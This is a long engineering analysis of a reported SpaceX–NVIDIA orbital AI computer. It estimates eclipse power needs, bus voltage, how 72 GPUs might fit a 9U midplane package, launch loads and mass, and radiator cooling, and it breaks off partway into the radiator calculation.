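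Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, sunlight isn't quite continuous at 600 km. The Earth's axis is tilted, and the orbit doesn't pass exactly over the poles. Around one of the two solstices these angles add up, and part of the orbit is in the Earth's shadow. A simple geometric calculation gives an eclipse season of about three months, with eclipses of up to 21 minutes. The satellite would be in the dark for about 4 percent of the year. A dawn-dusk orbit at about 1,400 km would avoid the shadow.

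| Orbit at 600 km | Longest eclipse | Eclipses per year | Energy to keep computing at 175 kW | Array output needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noon-midnight | 35 minutes | 5,400 | 100 kWh | 290 kW |
| Dawn-dusk | 21 minutes | 1,400 | 60 kWh | 230 kW |

With only about 1,400 eclipses a year, the designers could drain the battery further each time. If they used 80 percent of its capacity, a 75 kWh battery would be enough, and it would weigh about 375 kg under the same assumption as before. The array would need to supply about 230 kW in the worst weeks, or around 240 kW including conversion losses. This is close to Musk's October figure and more than the 210 kW array could supply. SpaceX may have enlarged the array for this reason, but it hasn't said so.

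The company could avoid even this battery by pausing most computing while the satellite is in shadow. It would lose about 4 percent of the year's computing time, and would need to move running jobs to other satellites or save them and resume later. The satellite would still need a small battery to run the communications, controls and pumps, and some storage to cover peaks above the array's output. With so little spare mass, this could be the better choice.

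### From the array to the chips

Solar cells produce direct current (DC) and processors run on it, but at a much lower voltage. A regulator holds the solar array near the voltage at which it yields the most power and feeds the bus, the main circuit, which also connects to the battery. Converters then lower the voltage to the roughly 50 volts that standard NVL72 compute trays accept, and other converters on the boards lower it to less than 1 volt for the chips.

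Current is power divided by voltage. A 175 kW computer draws about 3,200 amperes at 54 volts, which is within the normal range for a nominal 50-volt supply, and about 220 amperes at 800 volts. At the 250 kW peak, it draws about 4,600 amperes at 54 volts and 310 at 800 volts.

The difference matters because the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. If the power has to travel 5 m to the computer and the designers accept a 1 percent loss, the outgoing and return conductors would need about 90 kg of copper at 54 volts, but less than half a kilogram at 800 volts. A wire that thin would overheat, so the real cable would have to be thicker, but it would still need only a few kilograms of copper. For a fixed percentage loss, the copper's mass also grows with the square of the distance. A 20-meter run at 54 volts would need about 1.5 tons, which makes that voltage impractical for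 carrying power in from the wings.

Exposed high-voltage parts can arc in the thin, electrically charged gas at this altitude, and a large solar array has many cell edges and joints to insulate. The International Space Station's panels operate at about 160 volts. SpaceX could run its panels at a moderate voltage and raise it where the wings meet the body, but that would require another converter. It hasn't published AI1's bus voltage, so 800 volts is only an example, chosen because data centers are moving toward it.

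Whatever the power source, the final voltage conversion has to happen next to the processor. A GPU that draws 1,800 watts at 0.8 volts, a typical voltage for such chips, needs 2,250 amperes. Only a very short path can carry that much current without wasting a large share of the power, so the smaller package has to keep the final converters on its boards.

The satellite can leave out the rectifiers, which convert alternating current to direct current in the standard rack's power shelves. A data center that supplies 800 volts DC could also remove them from the rack. The satellite still needs fuses or electronic switches to isolate a fault, and a step-down stage if its bus runs above 50 volts. It also needs spare converters, because nobody can replace a failed one.

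The satellite still needs the shelves' capacitors, or something like them, to smooth swings in the GPUs' load. On the ground, the grid can absorb part of that variation, but AI1 has only its array and battery. If the load exceeds what the array can deliver and nothing else makes up the difference at once, the array's voltage collapses and its output falls. The 28.8 kJ that the standard rack stores could cover a jump from 175 to 250 kW for about 0.4 seconds, so the battery and its converters would have to take over within that time.

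Removing the rectifiers saves some energy as well as space. If they are 97.5 percent efficient, a 175 kW computer on the ground loses about 4.5 kW in them. The satellite avoids that loss but loses power in its regulator and step-down converters. If each of those two stages is 97 percent efficient, the array has to produce 186 kW to deliver 175 kW, and the other 11 kW becomes heat that the radiators must shed.

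Shrinking the computer from 48U to 9U doesn't reduce the power its processors need. In the Max-Q setting it needs about 180 kW, slightly more than AI1's reported average power. The satellite could therefore run its computer near that setting most of the time, but running it at Max-P's 220 kW all day would exceed the average by a quarter. SpaceX could lower the GPUs' power limits to stay within the average, but the same chips would then do less computing.

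## The November 2026 report of Kessel and how 72 GPUs could fit in 9U

In August, Musk called the orbital computer denser and lighter than a traditional rack, but he didn't describe its layout. The first detailed account of Kessel came on November 11, 2026, in a SemiAnalysis post on X that described the trays, their arrangement and the circuit board that joins them. Those details are enough to estimate the machine's minimum height, which is useful because the 9U figure has a much weaker source than the rest.

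### The reported design

Kessel keeps the NVL72's 72 GPU packages, 36 CPUs and 9 switch trays. It also keeps the 18 compute trays, according to 凤凰网's account of the post, so each compute tray would still carry four GPUs and two CPUs.

Kessel's trays sit back to back with a midplane between them, rather than all facing the same way. Jin (2026), in *SpaceX готовит собственную серверную стойку Kessel с 72 ускорителями Nvidia Rubin*, writes that the compute trays are on one side of the midplane and the switch trays on the other.

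The midplane has 84 layers of M10 laminate and is passive, which means it has connectors and traces but no chips to boost the signals. This leaves few parts that can fail in use, but it makes signal quality depend more on the material and the length of the traces.

SemiAnalysis calls Kessel a "mini Kyber" for use on the ground and in orbit. "Half a Kyber" would be more exact, because each of Kyber's two chassis holds as many GPUs and CPUs as Kessel. 财联社's *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026) compares Kessel with a Kyber of 576 GPUs, but 576 is the number of dies, so the comparison makes Kessel look like one-eighth of a Kyber.

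NVIDIA normally supplies its processors on finished circuit boards, known as L6 assemblies, but SpaceX reportedly plans to buy the GPUs, CPUs, switches and network components from NVIDIA and get the rest elsewhere. According to 金融界's *只买芯片不买整机！SpaceX能如愿“去英伟达化”吗？* (2026), SpaceX would choose its own circuit boards, connectors, power components and cooling parts, which until now only the largest cloud companies have tried. It could therefore change the size and shape of the trays, but it would also take on the integration risk that parts that work separately fail when they run together. That risk is serious for NVLink, whose signals travel in both directions over the same wires. NVIDIA has made this work with its own boards and cables, and SpaceX would have to do the same with different ones.

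All of these details come from SemiAnalysis. The accounts by 凤凰网, 金融界, 财联社 and Jin, along with ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026), retell its post or the Tom's Hardware article about it. None of the five quotes anyone at SpaceX or NVIDIA about Kessel. Their agreement on the numbers shows only that they copied the report correctly. The best independent support is Musk's statement in August that SpaceX and NVIDIA had designed an NVL72 for orbit, which confirms the general idea but none of the details.

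### The source of the 9U figure

It is unclear who first published the 9U height. 凤凰网, 金融界, 财联社, Jin and ServerNews all describe Kessel's processors and midplane, but none gives a height or calls the system horizontal. The figure may come from a diagram, a note for SemiAnalysis's subscribers or a later post. Someone may also have worked it out from the nine switch trays and 18 compute trays.

Nine standard rack units come to 40 cm, so the 40 cm figure isn't separate evidence. It does indicate that 9U refers to standard units rather than those of Open Rack, a wider type of rack that began as a Facebook project. Open Rack units are 48 mm, according to 楊 (2026) in *OCP機櫃與刀鋒伺服器模組拆裝*, so nine of them would be 43 cm.

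The tray counts come from a named research firm, but the 9U height is unconfirmed and has no known source, so the best available test is whether the reported parts would fit.

### Fitting 27 trays into 9U

SemiAnalysis describes a layout that puts the nine switch trays behind the compute trays. This shortens the stack of trays from 27U to 18U, or 80 cm, which is still twice the reported height. To reach 9U, SpaceX would also have to divide the compute trays between two stacks or turn the whole machine on its side.

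Neither step appears in the five accounts, so the layouts below are reconstructions. They assume trays 44 cm wide and 80 cm deep. The width is typical of equipment for a standard 19-inch rack, and the depth is a round number that leaves room for the cable spine and manifolds in a 120 cm cabinet. SpaceX may well have changed both.

The simplest way to reach 9U is to make three stacks of nine trays, two of compute trays and one of switch trays. The reported midplane has the switch trays on its far side, so the switch stack would more likely sit behind the two compute stacks than beside them. The machine would then be 88 cm wide, compared with about 132 cm if all three stacks stood in a row. This is the "flat" layout in the table, because every tray lies flat, as in a normal rack.

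The trays could also stand on edge, as Kyber's compute trays do, according to Tom's Hardware. The thickness of each tray would then add to the machine's width, and the width of a tray would set the machine's height. Eighteen compute trays in a row would be 80 cm wide and 44 cm tall, or 9.9U.

| Layout | Height | Width | Depth | Volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard NVL72 cabinet | 230 cm (48U inside) | 60 cm | 120 cm | 1.66 m³ |
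| Upright: one stack of 18 compute trays, switches behind | 80 cm (18U) | 44 cm | 160 cm | 0.56 m³ |
| Flat: two stacks of nine compute trays, switches behind | 40 cm (9U) | 88 cm | 160 cm | 0.56 m³ |
| On edge: the upright layout turned on its side | 44 cm (9.9U) | 80 cm | 160 cm | 0.56 m³ |

The three reconstructed layouts include only the trays and the gaps between them. A real machine also needs an enclosure, a few centimeters of depth for the midplane and its connectors, and space for power and coolant to reach the trays.

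The flat layout matches the 9U figure exactly but leaves almost no spare room. Manufacturers usually make a 1U tray about 0.8 mm thinner than its slot, so nine trays leave only about 7 mm for a floor and a lid. If the 9U figure is right, it is probably the height of the space for the trays, and the finished box is somewhat taller.

The on-edge layout fits only if SpaceX makes the trays narrower. At 44 cm they are 4 cm too wide for 9U, and at the 53.7 cm that 楊 gives for Open Rack equipment they would need about 12U. SpaceX reportedly doesn't plan to use NVIDIA's boards, so it could design narrower ones, but it would have to fit four GPUs, two CPUs and their cooling into 10 percent less width, perhaps by making the trays deeper.

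The on-edge layout fits worse, but it is the upright layout turned by 90 degrees, so SpaceX could use the same chassis and midplane on the ground and in satellites. On the ground, the chassis would stand upright and take up 18U at the width of a normal rack. In a satellite, it would lie on its side, since nothing has to stand upright in orbit and "height" can mean the shortest dimension. Kyber's midplane would also be a useful starting point, because ServeTheHome counted 18 columns of connectors on the prototype, and Kessel's 18 compute trays would need one column each.

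The word "horizontal" could describe trays that lie flat, or a rack that lies on its side with its trays on edge. The flat layout better matches the reported 9U, but the on-edge layout seems more suitable for a machine that has to work in both places.

Depth is a problem for all three reconstructions. Two 80 cm trays, back to back, would stick out of a cabinet 120 cm deep. SpaceX could use a deeper cabinet or shorten the compute trays, whose front half mostly holds network cards, storage and management parts. A satellite probably needs less of that equipment, since its links to other satellites carry much less data than a data center's network. If the compute trays were 40 cm deep, the whole machine would be 120 cm deep and take up only 0.42 cubic meters. 财联社 includes network components among the parts SpaceX plans to buy from NVIDIA, so at least the ground version would probably keep some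 of them.

### Where the height goes

Going from 48U to 9U removes 39U. A little over half of that, 21U, comes from the power shelves, management switches and spare space, which a satellite can leave out or put elsewhere. The rest comes from spreading the trays out. Moving the switch trays behind the compute trays saves 9U, and splitting the compute trays into two stacks saves another 9U.

Some of the removed equipment has to go somewhere else. A satellite still needs power converters. On the ground, SpaceX could move the power shelves to a separate cabinet, as Chu and colleagues expect some large customers to do with the standard rack. That would make the computer shorter, but the data center would hold nearly as much equipment as before.

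Replacing the cables with a midplane makes the other changes easier, because cables would be hard to route between back-to-back trays. It saves no height directly, because the cable spine stands behind the trays.

Splitting the 27 trays from a single 27U stack into three 9U stacks side by side cuts the height by two-thirds but triples the width. At the assumed dimensions, the trays take up 0.42 cubic meters in either arrangement.

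At 9U, the flat layout is 81 percent shorter than the standard 48U rack, but it covers about twice the floor area, 1.41 square meters compared with 0.72. Its volume is 66 percent smaller. Nearly all of that saving comes from leaving out the power shelves, the spare slots and the space around and behind the trays. If SpaceX had to add converters and pumps outside the box, the saving for the whole satellite would be smaller.

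About a quarter of the flat layout is also empty. The switch stack is half as wide as the two compute stacks in front of it, which leaves room for nine more trays beside it. Some of the converters or pumps could go there.

The estimated 0.56 cubic meters is 34 percent of the cabinet's volume, close to the one-third that TechSpot reports for Kyber Galaxy. The match may be a coincidence, because the estimate depends on an assumed tray depth. Trays 70 cm deep would give 30 percent.

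Fitting the system in 9U would be less useful on the ground. Five of these machines would fit in the height of a 48U rack, but together they would draw 0.9 to 1.1 megawatts, far more than the standard rack's busbar can carry. Most data centers would reach their power or cooling limit for the rack before they filled it.

### The 84-layer midplane

SemiAnalysis expects Kessel's 84 layers to be easier to manufacture than the 156 in the earlier Kyber plan, but says the lower count requires M10 laminate instead of M9. According to 金融界, SemiAnalysis left open whether the smaller version makes a midplane practical.

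Kessel's board may need fewer layers than Kyber's because it fits more pairs of wires on each one. Kessel has half as many GPUs as Kyber, but Kyber has two midplanes, so a board in either machine has to carry 5,184 pairs. If half the layers carry signals, each signal layer holds about 123 pairs in Kessel's 84-layer board and about 66 in Kyber's 156-layer board. Kessel's traces would have to be narrower, closer together or less direct, and each of these changes weakens the signal. M10 could make up for the loss. This explanation fits SemiAnalysis's account well.

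The 156-layer plan may instead have used a single midplane for all 144 GPUs. That board would have carried 10,368 pairs, or about 133 per signal layer, which is close to Kessel's density. Kessel would then need fewer layers only because it has fewer GPUs. The 78-layer Kyber board described in July also comes to about 133 pairs per signal layer, so the three layer counts would be consistent. This is a guess from arithmetic, but if it is right, Kessel's board is no easier to make than the 78-layer one that SemiAnalysis blamed for Kyber's delay.

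The back-to-back layout shortens the connections. The longest vertical run in the standard rack is about 80 cm. With the switches centered behind the compute trays, the longest run is about 56 cm in the upright and on-edge layouts and 58 cm in the flat one. These lengths assume that each tray's connectors are in the middle and that traces run only horizontally and vertically. Connectors at the edges could make some runs much longer.

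But a trace usually loses more signal per centimeter than a good cable. In a laminate with the illustrative values used earlier for Kyber, the insulation alone would absorb about 9.4 dB over 58 cm at 50 GHz, letting through 12 percent of the signal's power. If that loss in decibels were a quarter lower, 20 percent would get through. The real difference between M9 and M10 may be larger or smaller, but even a modest improvement would help a receiver that has to separate a faint incoming signal from its own transmission.

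An 84-layer board still has far more layers than a modern high-end server motherboard, which has 15 to 20 according to ServerNews. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of success, as assumed earlier for Kyber, 43 percent of 84-layer boards would work, compared with 21 percent of 156-layer boards. The manufacturer would have to start an average of 2.3 boards for each working midplane, instead of 4.8.

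Better yield can offset the cost of a more expensive laminate. 财联社 considers it almost certain that M10 will raise the cost of materials. Under the same assumptions, and for boards of equal area, M10 could cost up to 3.8 times as much per layer as M9 before the materials for a working Kessel board cost more than those for a working 156-layer board. If the manufacturer tested partial stacks and reached equal yields, the limit would be 1.9 times. Kessel's board would save nothing compared with a 78-layer M9 board, because it has more layers and uses the costlier material.

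ServerNews doubts that the midplane will lower production costs, even though it removes thousands of cables. It expects the project to make economic sense only if SpaceX saves more by buying its own parts and omitting the cables than it spends on the midplane. That seems right for the ground version but is less clear for satellites, where lower mass also has value, though the accounts of Kessel don't include the midplane's weight.

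The board's size adds to the difficulty. A midplane that covered the backs of all 18 compute trays would have an area of about 0.35 square meters in any of the three layouts, and its long side would be at least 80 cm. Circuit board factories commonly work with panels of about 46 by 61 cm. SpaceX could use a smaller board that reaches only as far as the connectors, but that would leave less room for the traces.

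SpaceX might need many of these boards. SemiAnalysis says the company has raised its target for computing capacity in 2027 to about 13 gigawatts, with 3.6 gigawatts under construction. Morgan Stanley expects slightly more than 8 gigawatts by the end of that year, according to 金融界. If Kessel accounted for a tenth of the 13 gigawatts at 220 kW per system, and cooling used no power, SpaceX would need about 5,900 working midplanes. At a yield of 43 percent, its suppliers would have to start making nearly 14,000.

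None of the five accounts describes a finished midplane, a measured yield or a test of NVLink running through the midplane. For the first satellites, a successful link test would matter more than a good yield, since each satellite needs only one midplane. The manufacturer can test a bare midplane before anyone connects a GPU to it, so SpaceX could afford to scrap several for every one it launches. Scrapping midplanes at the same rate for thousands of ground systems could make NVIDIA's cables cheaper.

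## The December 2026 announcement of Kyber Galaxy and fitting the package into a satellite

On December 1, 2026, about three weeks after SemiAnalysis described Kessel, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital computer with the same processor counts and its own midplane. NVIDIA presented it at its GTC conference in Washington and said it was designing the system with SpaceX for the Starmind satellites. Unlike Kessel, Kyber Galaxy has an official description and a stated weight, which can be used to estimate how much a satellite would benefit from the smaller package.

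### What NVIDIA announced

In a technical post the same day, NVIDIA (2026) describes 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs joined by a "cableless NVLink midplane." GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) adds that the package has 18 compute blades and nine switch blades, and that the midplane replaces the cable spine of the Oberon rack. "Cableless" seems to refer only to these NVLink connections. The package still needs power lines and coolant hoses, and NVIDIA may have kept short cables inside the switch blades, as it did in Kyber.

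Some news reports give 32 CPUs instead of 36. Voltgrid News traces the lower number to CNBC and notes that NVIDIA's release gives 36. The lower number is almost certainly a mistake, since 36 CPUs make two for each of the 18 compute blades and 32 don't divide evenly.

NVIDIA projects up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format for AI calculations. That works out to 50 petaflops per GPU, the same peak NVIDIA advertises for Rubin on the ground. This peak is a rating for the chips, and GeekRadar points out that NVIDIA gives no figure for what a satellite could sustain.

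The company hasn't published a power figure for Kyber Galaxy either. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA's October datasheet for the ground rack lists 156, 187 and 227 kW for three operating profiles. AI1's reported average of 175 kW falls between the lower two.

NVIDIA is aiming for a 2027 launch, which is compatible with Musk's fourth-quarter target. However, Voltgrid News notes that the press release contains no date, and TechSpot found the usual disclaimer that NVIDIA will offer features when and if they become available.

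NVIDIA also wants other space companies to build on the design, which it calls a reference architecture. Ian Buck, its vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, described the package as typical in size for a commercial satellite payload. Its mass may be typical, but it needs far more power than a typical payload, since even a large communications satellite generates only around 20 kW. The technical post also mentions a version based on the four-GPU Vera Rubin NVL4. At one-eighteenth of the larger system's power, it would need about 10 kW, so it would suit many more satellites.

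### What the one-third and the half ton include

The one-third figure compares the package's volume with that of the standard Vera Rubin NVL72 in its Oberon rack. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) compares the package with a Kyber rack instead, probably because of the name. A Kyber rack holds 144 GPUs, so fitting 72 into a third of its volume would raise GPU density by only 50 percent, whereas fitting them into a third of the NVL72's volume triples it.

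In its release, NVIDIA confusingly promises the same "compute density" in one-third of the size, according to Voltgrid News. The same number of GPUs in a third of the volume would be denser, so NVIDIA presumably means the same computing capacity.

It is also unclear whether NVIDIA has reached these numbers yet. One-third of the mass and volume is described as a target in the technical post's opening summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, and GeekRadar also calls both numbers targets. But Buck told reporters that engineers had made the system about three times smaller and lighter, and that it weighs about 0.5 metric tons.

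The two mass figures don't quite agree. A third of the standard rack's 1,814 kg is 605 kg, roughly 100 kg more than half a ton. Buck may have rounded down or had a lighter rack of about 1.5 tons in mind. The difference doesn't change much for the satellite.

A bigger uncertainty is what the half ton covers. TechSpot says it's unclear whether the figure includes the radiators, solar arrays and other satellite hardware, while GeekRadar says the one-third targets describe the compute package alone. The half ton can't include the solar arrays, since even the smaller June array would probably weigh more than that. Buck's word "payload" also suggests that the figure excludes them, because satellite builders use it for the equipment that does the satellite's job, not the parts that power, cool and steer it.

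The pumps and power converters could be inside the package or elsewhere in the satellite. The standard rack's weight includes its power shelves but not the equipment that pumps its coolant. If Kyber Galaxy's weight excludes both, part of the reduction comes from moving the power converters out of the package.

Half a ton is low even for the 27 blades alone, which would weigh 18.5 kg each. If the enclosure, midplane and coolant pipes make up a fifth of the mass, the blades average about 15 kg, roughly the weight of an ordinary 1U server without large GPUs or cold plates. Unless the half-ton figure is optimistic, NVIDIA and SpaceX must have lightened the blades as well as removed the cabinet and power shelves.

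### Whether Kyber Galaxy is Kessel

| | Kessel | Kyber Galaxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | SemiAnalysis | NVIDIA |
| Processors | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs |
| Modules | 18 compute trays, 9 switch trays | 18 compute blades, 9 switch blades |
| NVLink connection | Passive midplane, 84 layers | Midplane, layer count not published |
| Height | 9U, from an unknown source | Not published |
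| Mass | Not reported | About 0.5 tons |
| Designer | SpaceX, using NVIDIA's chips | NVIDIA and SpaceX |
| Intended use | Ground and orbit | Orbit |
| Users | SpaceX | SpaceX first, possibly others |

The matching processor counts are weak evidence that these are the same machine. Both are versions of the NVL72, so they would have 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs even if separate teams had designed them. The midplane is stronger evidence, because no other version of the NVL72 is known to use one. SpaceX also has little reason to pay for two midplanes, each with its own signal testing and manufacturing problems, when one could serve both purposes.

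The names fit as well. SemiAnalysis called Kessel a "mini Kyber" before NVIDIA put Kyber in the orbital system's name. (Kessel and Kyber are also both names from *Star Wars*, though NVIDIA was using Kyber long before anyone reported on Kessel.)

The main difference between Kessel and Kyber Galaxy is NVIDIA's role. For Kessel, SpaceX reportedly plans to buy NVIDIA's chips and choose its own boards, connectors and cooling parts. For Kyber Galaxy, NVIDIA is co-designing the system and intends to let other companies use it. It would be odd for NVIDIA to offer other customers a design that SpaceX had developed to reduce its dependence on NVIDIA's finished hardware. But the two companies could share the midplane and layout while SpaceX buys its own parts for the ground version.

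StorageReview's *SpaceXAI adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* gives this some support. It reported in August that NVIDIA and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, were adapting the NVL72 for space while keeping its architecture and software in common with the ground system. ServerNews comes closest to connecting the two names. Its article on Kessel ends by noting that SpaceX and NVIDIA had been developing an orbital NVL72 for months, but it doesn't say whether Kessel is that system. GeekRadar's article on Kyber Galaxy doesn't mention Kessel.

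Kyber Galaxy is probably either the orbital version of Kessel or a closely related design with much the same midplane. Neither company has confirmed this, so Kessel's 9U size and 84 layers are not confirmed specifications of Kyber Galaxy, and Kyber Galaxy's half-ton weight may not apply to Kessel.

### The footprint of a 9U box

A box with a third of the standard 48U rack's volume and the same width and depth would be 16U tall, or 71 cm. Fitting that volume into 9U would take 16/9, or about 1.8 times, the footprint, which is 1.28 square meters instead of the standard rack's 0.72.

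This assumes that Kyber Galaxy is a rectangular box 9U tall and that NVIDIA measured the standard rack by its 48 units. AiSeek's *Kyber Galaxy pairs 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs* (2026) compared two accounts and found no absolute dimensions in either. If NVIDIA instead used the outside of the cabinet, which is 230 cm tall, the box would cover 1.38 square meters, or 1.9 times the rack's footprint.

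Both results are close to the 1.41 square meters covered by the flat, side-by-side layout reconstructed for Kessel. That layout would cover 1.28 square meters if the trays were 73 cm deep instead of 80. The on-edge layout also covers 1.28 square meters, but it is slightly taller than 9U.

So Kyber Galaxy could be 9U tall, but the volume doesn't confirm that, because a 16U box with an ordinary footprint would match NVIDIA's claim equally well.

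### Mounting and stacking

Comparing 9U with 48U exaggerates the benefit for a satellite, because SpaceX could lay a standard rack on its side. The rack would then be 60 cm tall (its original width) and cover 2.76 square meters. A 9U box is a third shorter and covers about half the area.

The lower height could still matter when the satellites are stacked for launch. SpaceX builds its Starlink satellites as flat panels and stacks them inside the rocket. On test flights, Starship has released dummy Starlinks one at a time through a slot in its side. If AI1 uses a similar system, its thickness will determine how many fit in a stack and whether each can pass through the slot.

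A rough calculation shows how tight the space might be. Starship is 9 m in diameter. Suppose its cargo space is 8 m across and 15 m tall, and holds 40 satellites in two side-by-side stacks of 20. Each satellite could then be up to 75 cm thick, with a body of about 5.7 by 2.8 m, or 16 square meters. A standard rack on its side would leave 15 cm above or below it for the satellite's floor, frame and folded panels, while a 9U box would leave 35 cm.

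But the solar arrays take up far more of this space than the computer does. A 250 kW array covers roughly 1,000 square meters with ordinary silicon cells. If each folded layer is 1 cm thick, including hinges and padding, the array alone fills 10 of the satellite's 12 cubic meters, while the compute package fills about 0.55. Reducing the layers to 5 mm would free up 5 cubic meters, more than shrinking the computer further could save.

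A wide, low box is easier to attach to a flat body because the designers can bolt it down at many points around its large base. They can also place it near the middle, between the two wings. This placement helps because the thrusters have to push close to the satellite's center of mass to avoid turning the satellite. If the rest of the satellite weighs 2 tons and is balanced around its middle, a half-ton package mounted 1 m to one side moves the center of mass by 20 cm. A standard rack in the same place moves it by 48 cm.

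### Launch loads

A data center rack mostly has to support its own weight, while a computer on a satellite must also withstand being pushed sideways and shaken for several minutes during launch. The table shows the overturning moment, the turning force that would tend to tip the computer off its mount, at an illustrative sideways acceleration of 2 g, assuming each center of mass is halfway up.

| Computer | Mass | Height of center of mass | Overturning moment |
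| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard rack, upright | 1.8 tons | 115 cm | 41 kN·m |
| Standard rack, on its side | 1.8 tons | 30 cm | 10.7 kN·m |
| 9U box | 0.5 tons | 20 cm | 2.0 kN·m |

The 9U box has one-twentieth of the upright rack's moment. Laying the standard rack on its side would by itself reduce the moment nearly fourfold. Most of the remaining reduction comes from the 9U box's lower mass, and the difference in height between the two boxes contributes only a factor of 1.5.

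The midplane is a large board held at its edges, so it can vibrate during launch, a problem the standard rack doesn't have. If it measures 80 by 44 cm, is 1 cm thick, and is about as stiff and dense as an ordinary circuit board, it would vibrate most easily at around 90 Hz, well within the range that a rocket excites. If resonance amplifies a 1 g vibration at that frequency twentyfold, the middle of the board would move about 0.6 mm in each direction. A stiffening bar across the middle would raise the frequency to around 150 Hz and cut the movement to about 0.2 mm. The mass of the connectors would make both cases somewhat worse.

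Movements this small can still damage connectors. Each contact is a metal spring that presses on a thin plated surface, and repeated rubbing can wear through the plating. Each of the 5,184 pairs of NVLink wires passes through two connectors, which makes more than 20,000 signal contacts. The standard rack has the same number, so the midplane doesn't remove this risk. The midplane eliminates cables that could chafe or work loose, but it is much stiffer than cables, which bend and let neighboring trays move slightly without straining their connectors.

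The blades also need firmer support than trays in a data center. Blind-mate connectors usually have some play to help them line up, which lets a blade rattle during launch. A 15 kg blade accelerating at 2 g along its slot exerts a force of about 300 newtons on whatever holds it. Latches or wedges should transfer that load to the frame, because the connectors aren't made to carry it.

Cold plates have a similar weakness because they are heavy pieces of metal clamped to fragile chips. Strong shaking can open a gap between the plate and the chip or crack the chip package. A gap of a fraction of a millimeter would overheat a GPU that draws 1,800 watts. The hoses and couplings also have to stay sealed while the blades and pipes move relative to each other.

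The orientation of the trays could affect how well they withstand launch. If the satellites lie flat in a vertical stack, the rocket's main thrust acts at right angles to flat trays and bends their boards under the weight of the chips and cold plates. Trays on edge would take the thrust along the plane of the board, where it is much stiffer. This favors the on-edge layout, even though it fits the reported 9U less well. The benefit is only partial because engine noise and vibration shake the cargo in every direction.

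SpaceX has launched thousands of satellites and knows how to test hardware for launch. A shaker table can reproduce the vibration of launch, and engineers can test the NVLink connections before and after to look for damage. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia has published results from such a test of Kyber Galaxy.

### Launch mass

Replacing a standard rack with a half-ton package saves about 1.3 tons per satellite. The number of extra satellites this allows depends on how much the rest of each satellite weighs. SpaceX's ratio of 70 kW per ton implied a satellite of 2.5 tons at the reported average power or 3.6 tons at the peak. If those totals include a half-ton computer, the rest weighs 2.0 or 3.1 tons.

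The table uses an assumed Starship payload of 100 metric tons and leaves out the equipment that holds the satellites in place. Because nobody would launch a standard rack unmodified, the table also includes one without its cabinet and power shelves, at an assumed weight of 1.2 tons.

| Computer | Satellites per launch, rest of satellite 2.0 tons | Satellites per launch, rest of satellite 3.1 tons |
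| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard rack, 1.8 tons | 26 | 20 |
| Stripped rack, 1.2 tons | 31 | 23 |
| Kyber Galaxy, 0.5 tons | 40 | 27 |

Kyber Galaxy would therefore allow 7 to 14 more satellites per launch than the standard rack, an increase of 35 to 54 percent. The increase over the stripped rack is 17 to 29 percent, which is probably the fairer measure of the redesign. If the package weighed 605 kg instead of half a ton, each launch could carry 38 of the lighter satellites instead of 40.

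These gains apply only if Starship reaches its weight limit before it runs out of room. If it runs out of room first, the smaller package saves about 1.1 cubic meters on a 12-cubic-meter satellite, and SpaceX could fit only about 9 percent more satellites. With the dimensions assumed above, 40 satellites of 2.5 tons each would about reach both limits, so SpaceX might need thinner solar arrays to benefit fully from the lighter computer.

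Voltgrid News reports that in November the US Federal Communications Commission approved up to 1 million Starmind satellites. Launching that many would take 25,000 flights at 40 satellites each, compared with about 38,500 at 26 each. Musk said in NVIDIA's release that launching at scale depends on making Starship fully reusable.

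## Carrying the heat from a smaller box to the radiators

The smaller package uses as much power as the full rack would at the same settings, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. On the ground, the heat ends up in the outdoor air, but a satellite has no air around it and can lose heat only as infrared radiation from its outer surfaces. SpaceX is responsible for most of the cooling work. NVIDIA lists the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling among the things its partners provide for Kyber Galaxy, which makes it more likely that the half-ton figure leaves out the radiators.

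### From the chips to the panels

The June design for AI1 had up to 110 square meters of deployable liquid radiators, redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, according to Tom's Hardware. Notebookcheck listed the same radiator area in July. In December, GeekRadar described a similar design for Kyber Galaxy, in which a liquid loop carries heat from the processors to radiators that unfold in orbit.

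The first step is the same as in a data center, but the later ones differ:

| Step | Ground rack | Satellite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip to coolant | Cold plates | Cold plates |
| Pumping | A unit elsewhere in the building that serves several racks | Pumps on each satellite |
| Heat exchange | From the rack's coolant to the building's water | Possibly to a second coolant (not published) |
| Final release | Outdoor air | Infrared radiation from panels |

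The satellite therefore has to carry pumps and radiators to replace equipment that sits outside the standard rack. Its coolant loop also needs a gas trap, because without gravity, gas bubbles drift with the coolant and can stall a pump. On the ground, bubbles rise to the top of the loop, where technicians can vent them.

Vacuum also makes it harder to cool small parts inside the package. In a data center, those without a cold plate lose some heat to the air, even in a tray with no fans. In orbit, each of these parts needs a solid path to something cold, unless SpaceX seals the package and fills it with gas.

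SpaceX hasn't named its coolant. TechSpot thinks water is unlikely and ammonia more plausible. Water carries heat well, but it can freeze in the radiators and burst them. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes water anyway and relies on continuous sunlight to keep it liquid. AI1 would pass through shadows of up to 21 minutes for part of the year. If it paused its computer during an eclipse and kept the coolant moving, the water could reach its freezing point in about ten minutes. (This assumes 160 square meters of panels that weigh 800 kg and hold 100 kg of water.)

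Ammonia stays liquid down to −78°C, but at 65°C that requires a pressure of about 30 atmospheres. It also corrodes copper, the usual material for cold plates. The International Space Station uses water inside and ammonia outside, with a heat exchanger between them. If SpaceX did the same and the temperature dropped 5 degrees across the exchanger, the radiators would have to be about 6 percent larger.

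### How much area the radiators need

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

*P* = *εσA*(*T*⁴ − *Ts*⁴)

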